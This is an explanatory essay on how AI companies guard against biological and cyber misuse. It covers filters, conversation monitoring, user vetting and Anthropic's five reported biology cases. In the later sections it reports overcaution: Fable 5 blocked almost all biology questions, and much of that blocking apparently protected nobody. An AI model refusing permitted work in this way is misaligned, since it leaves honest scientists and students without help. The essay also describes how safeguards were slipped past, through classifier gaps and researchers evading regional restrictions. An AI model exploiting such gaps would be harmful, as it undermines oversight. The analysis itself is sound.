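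OpenAI's Critical threshold clearly concerns execution, and so do the precautions it leads to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It tightened restrictions on the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions during training and testing, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new standard. These measures can stop an agent from running a dangerous repair, but they have no effect on a person who reads the model's explanation and makes the repair on their own computer.

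### Why a failed experiment is hard to filter

The pupil, a home brewer or someone growing a dangerous microbe could have sent the photograph of the flask and asked why the broth had gone cloudy. The same advice about a fresh batch and a second flask could help any of them. Similarly, a script that stops because it received text instead of a number gives the same error whether it is averaging temperatures or sorting stolen bank records.

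Someone who wants written instructions usually has to name what they want to make, but someone who wants help fixing a problem may only need to describe the symptom. A filter for dangerous topics, the natural safeguard if troubleshooting is just information, therefore has less to detect. It still has some effect, because a person who hides what they are growing also withholds a fact the model may need. Withholding it probably reduces the quality of the help a little for a common failure such as contamination and more for an unusual one.

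Knowing the organism isn't enough to determine the purpose either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

Harmful projects are rare, which adds to the difficulty. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 100,000 troubleshooting conversations serves a harmful project, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Even if engineers cut the false alarms by 85%, the filter would still stop about 158 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

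### Judging the message, the conversation or the user

Checking single messages is the fastest approach. An October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes beside its policy describes classifiers that score an answer while the model is writing it and can stop the answer partway. This works best when one answer contains the dangerous material, but troubleshooting advice may be spread over thirty answers, each of which would look ordinary in a teaching laboratory.

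The same plan included slower checks after the answer, with a cheap model scanning everything and passing suspicious cases to a stronger one. OpenAI also has automated systems for GPT-5.6 that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Such a system might link a user's question about cloudy broth on Monday to their message on Thursday that nobody at the institute must find out about the work. Neither message means much alone, since scientists also keep secrets from rivals, but combined with others they might justify a closer look.

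A pattern takes time to appear, and by then the user may have received most of the help. This matters less in biology, where each round of troubleshooting is slow. In software, a user can finish fifty rounds before a human reviewer opens the file. Monitoring conversations therefore suits laboratory troubleshooting better than debugging, where a system that can interrupt the work immediately is more useful.

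Monitoring also requires the company to see and keep some record of what people write, which many businesses don't want. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards for business customers protect their data as well as keeping none of it would, while still letting the company police malicious use.

A company can instead check who the user is. The company then doesn't have to guess the purpose of every failed culture, and the check may stop lone beginners, whom a troubleshooter could help most and who have no institution to vouch for them. It is much less effective against a state programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They would have passed a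 background check because they were qualified and sincere about their work.

### Five biological cases from Anthropic

The September 2026 threat report that described the Russian-speaking espionage group also has a section on biology. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that its own platform may have been misused for biological weapons development. The section's five cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

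| Subject | What happened on Claude | Uplift, in Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | A classifier blocked help with a grant application; Claude later edited research documents | No estimate |
| Bird flu | Claude helped with study design, data analysis, interpreting experiments and editing | Limited, and mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | No estimate |
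| Animal venoms | Claude helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | No estimate |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Claude helped with redesign on a computer and with progress reports | No estimate |

None of these is a clear case of bench troubleshooting. The bird flu case comes closest, because the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and used it to interpret and prioritize experiments. But Anthropic describes the research plan as in its very early phases. The orthopoxvirus application included contingency strategies, but these covered failures that hadn't happened yet, so they are more like a written guide than a diagnosis.

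Five cases are not enough to conclude that troubleshooting is rare, however. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, and the people in them were trained scientists who may have had colleagues to ask. These cases may also have been easier to detect than troubleshooting. A grant application gives the organism, the aim and often the institution in one document, while a question about dying cells may contain none of these. If Anthropic's systems detect projects mainly by these details, they will find more planning and drafting than troubleshooting, regardless of how common each is.

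The classifiers stopped the original chikungunya requests. They also kept the bird flu researcher on two of Anthropic's weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which is partly why Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited. They did little to hinder the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these researchers were working on new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The orthopoxvirus application also got through, because it focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

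### How far to trust a company's account

Outside experts doubt that the cases reveal a weapons programme. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who points out that the pathogens already threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence of a weapons programme before drawing a conclusion. Several of the researchers had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which could mean that they wanted secrecy or only that they wanted the best tools.

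Anthropic had good reason to withhold the names of the institutions and countries and some details of the research, since identifying scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. But without this information, nobody outside the company can check its one estimate of uplift. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it runs the kind of trusted-user programme it recommends. However, it published three cases its own classifiers had let through, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out.

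Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Gounder notes that the company didn't say how many had notable potential for misuse. It also didn't say whether another company's model answered the chikungunya requests that Claude refused, so it is impossible to tell whether the refusals prevented anything.

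Gounder also quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credits Anthropic for the disclosure but stresses that its efforts were voluntary. In Bettelheim and Owens' *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), Inglesby argues that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. For claims about uplift, such a review would be most useful if the reviewers could read the conversations themselves.

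### Models for vetted scientists

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer some scientists models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June 2026, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block its answers in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customer organisations, which have to show that their research is legitimate and benefits the public, that they have strong safety oversight and that they can control which employees use the model. OpenAI continues to look for misuse after granting access and can withdraw it.

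This arrangement suits troubleshooting because a virologist can describe a failed experiment in full and continue through several rounds without a classifier ending the exchange. A mistake in vetting is also more serious, because fewer barriers remain between an approved customer and the model's full ability.

Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A biologist who doesn't qualify for Mythos is therefore using a model whose safeguards prevent it from helping as much as it could.

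### Who pays for a refusal

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, in what the company calls a fallback. Constantin reports that Anthropic's tests had found Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". The argument for blocking so broadly is that researchers can recover from a short delay, while a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

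Refusals may hinder secretive users more than most honest scientists, who can safely ask somebody else. But they are also a serious obstacle for honest people who have nobody to ask, such as a student with an absent supervisor or an amateur working at home.

A fallback is milder than a refusal, but it can still make a large difference over a long task. In the illustrative calculation, suppose the weaker model's advice gives a 45% chance of success on each of the second and third attempts, instead of 60%. The chance of finishing all four steps then falls from 62% to 39%, whether the user is making a vaccine or a weapon.

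The blocks soon caused complaints. Constantin describes harmless requests that set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session in the middle of a task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August, reports that biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's tests after it rewrote the rules its classifiers follow. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

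The size of that reduction suggests that much of the original blocking had protected nobody. Critics can go further and argue that the remaining refusals also do more harm than good, because determined people will use a more permissive model or run one on their own computer. The researchers on the chikungunya platform had another company's model available when Claude refused. If that model was just as good, the refusal did nothing for safety, and the same block hindered every honest virologist who met it.

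The bird flu case is evidence against this argument, since the researcher kept using Anthropic's weaker models for weeks. Refusals can reduce the quality of the help even when they don't stop the project. But this protection lasts only while unguarded models are clearly worse at diagnosis, and it will need regular testing as those models improve.

The balance between refusals and access is different in software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so it expects broad access to help defenders fix their systems before attackers exploit them. Its safeguards for the leading GPT-5.6 model also block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, and the company admits that they can get in the way of harmless users. Refusing a debugging request may leave a security flaw unfixed. Protecting people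 from a new virus takes longer than patching software, which is a reason to accept more refusals in virology than in programming.

Verified access looks like the best way to provide expert help with dangerous microbes, because it keeps that help available to people who can use it to develop vaccines and treatments. But a student team or a group of amateurs would have difficulty meeting OpenAI's conditions, and companies don't serve some countries at all. One biosecurity expert told Gounder that the people in the five cases could simply be legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts.

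Verification also can't sensibly cover all troubleshooting, because nobody should need a background check to ask about cloudy yeast. Yet if SecureBio's scientists are right, the simplest harmful projects would need troubleshooting help only with common failures like this. To stop those projects, companies would have to rely on noticing worrying patterns across conversations, and governments would have to rely on controlling who can obtain the materials.
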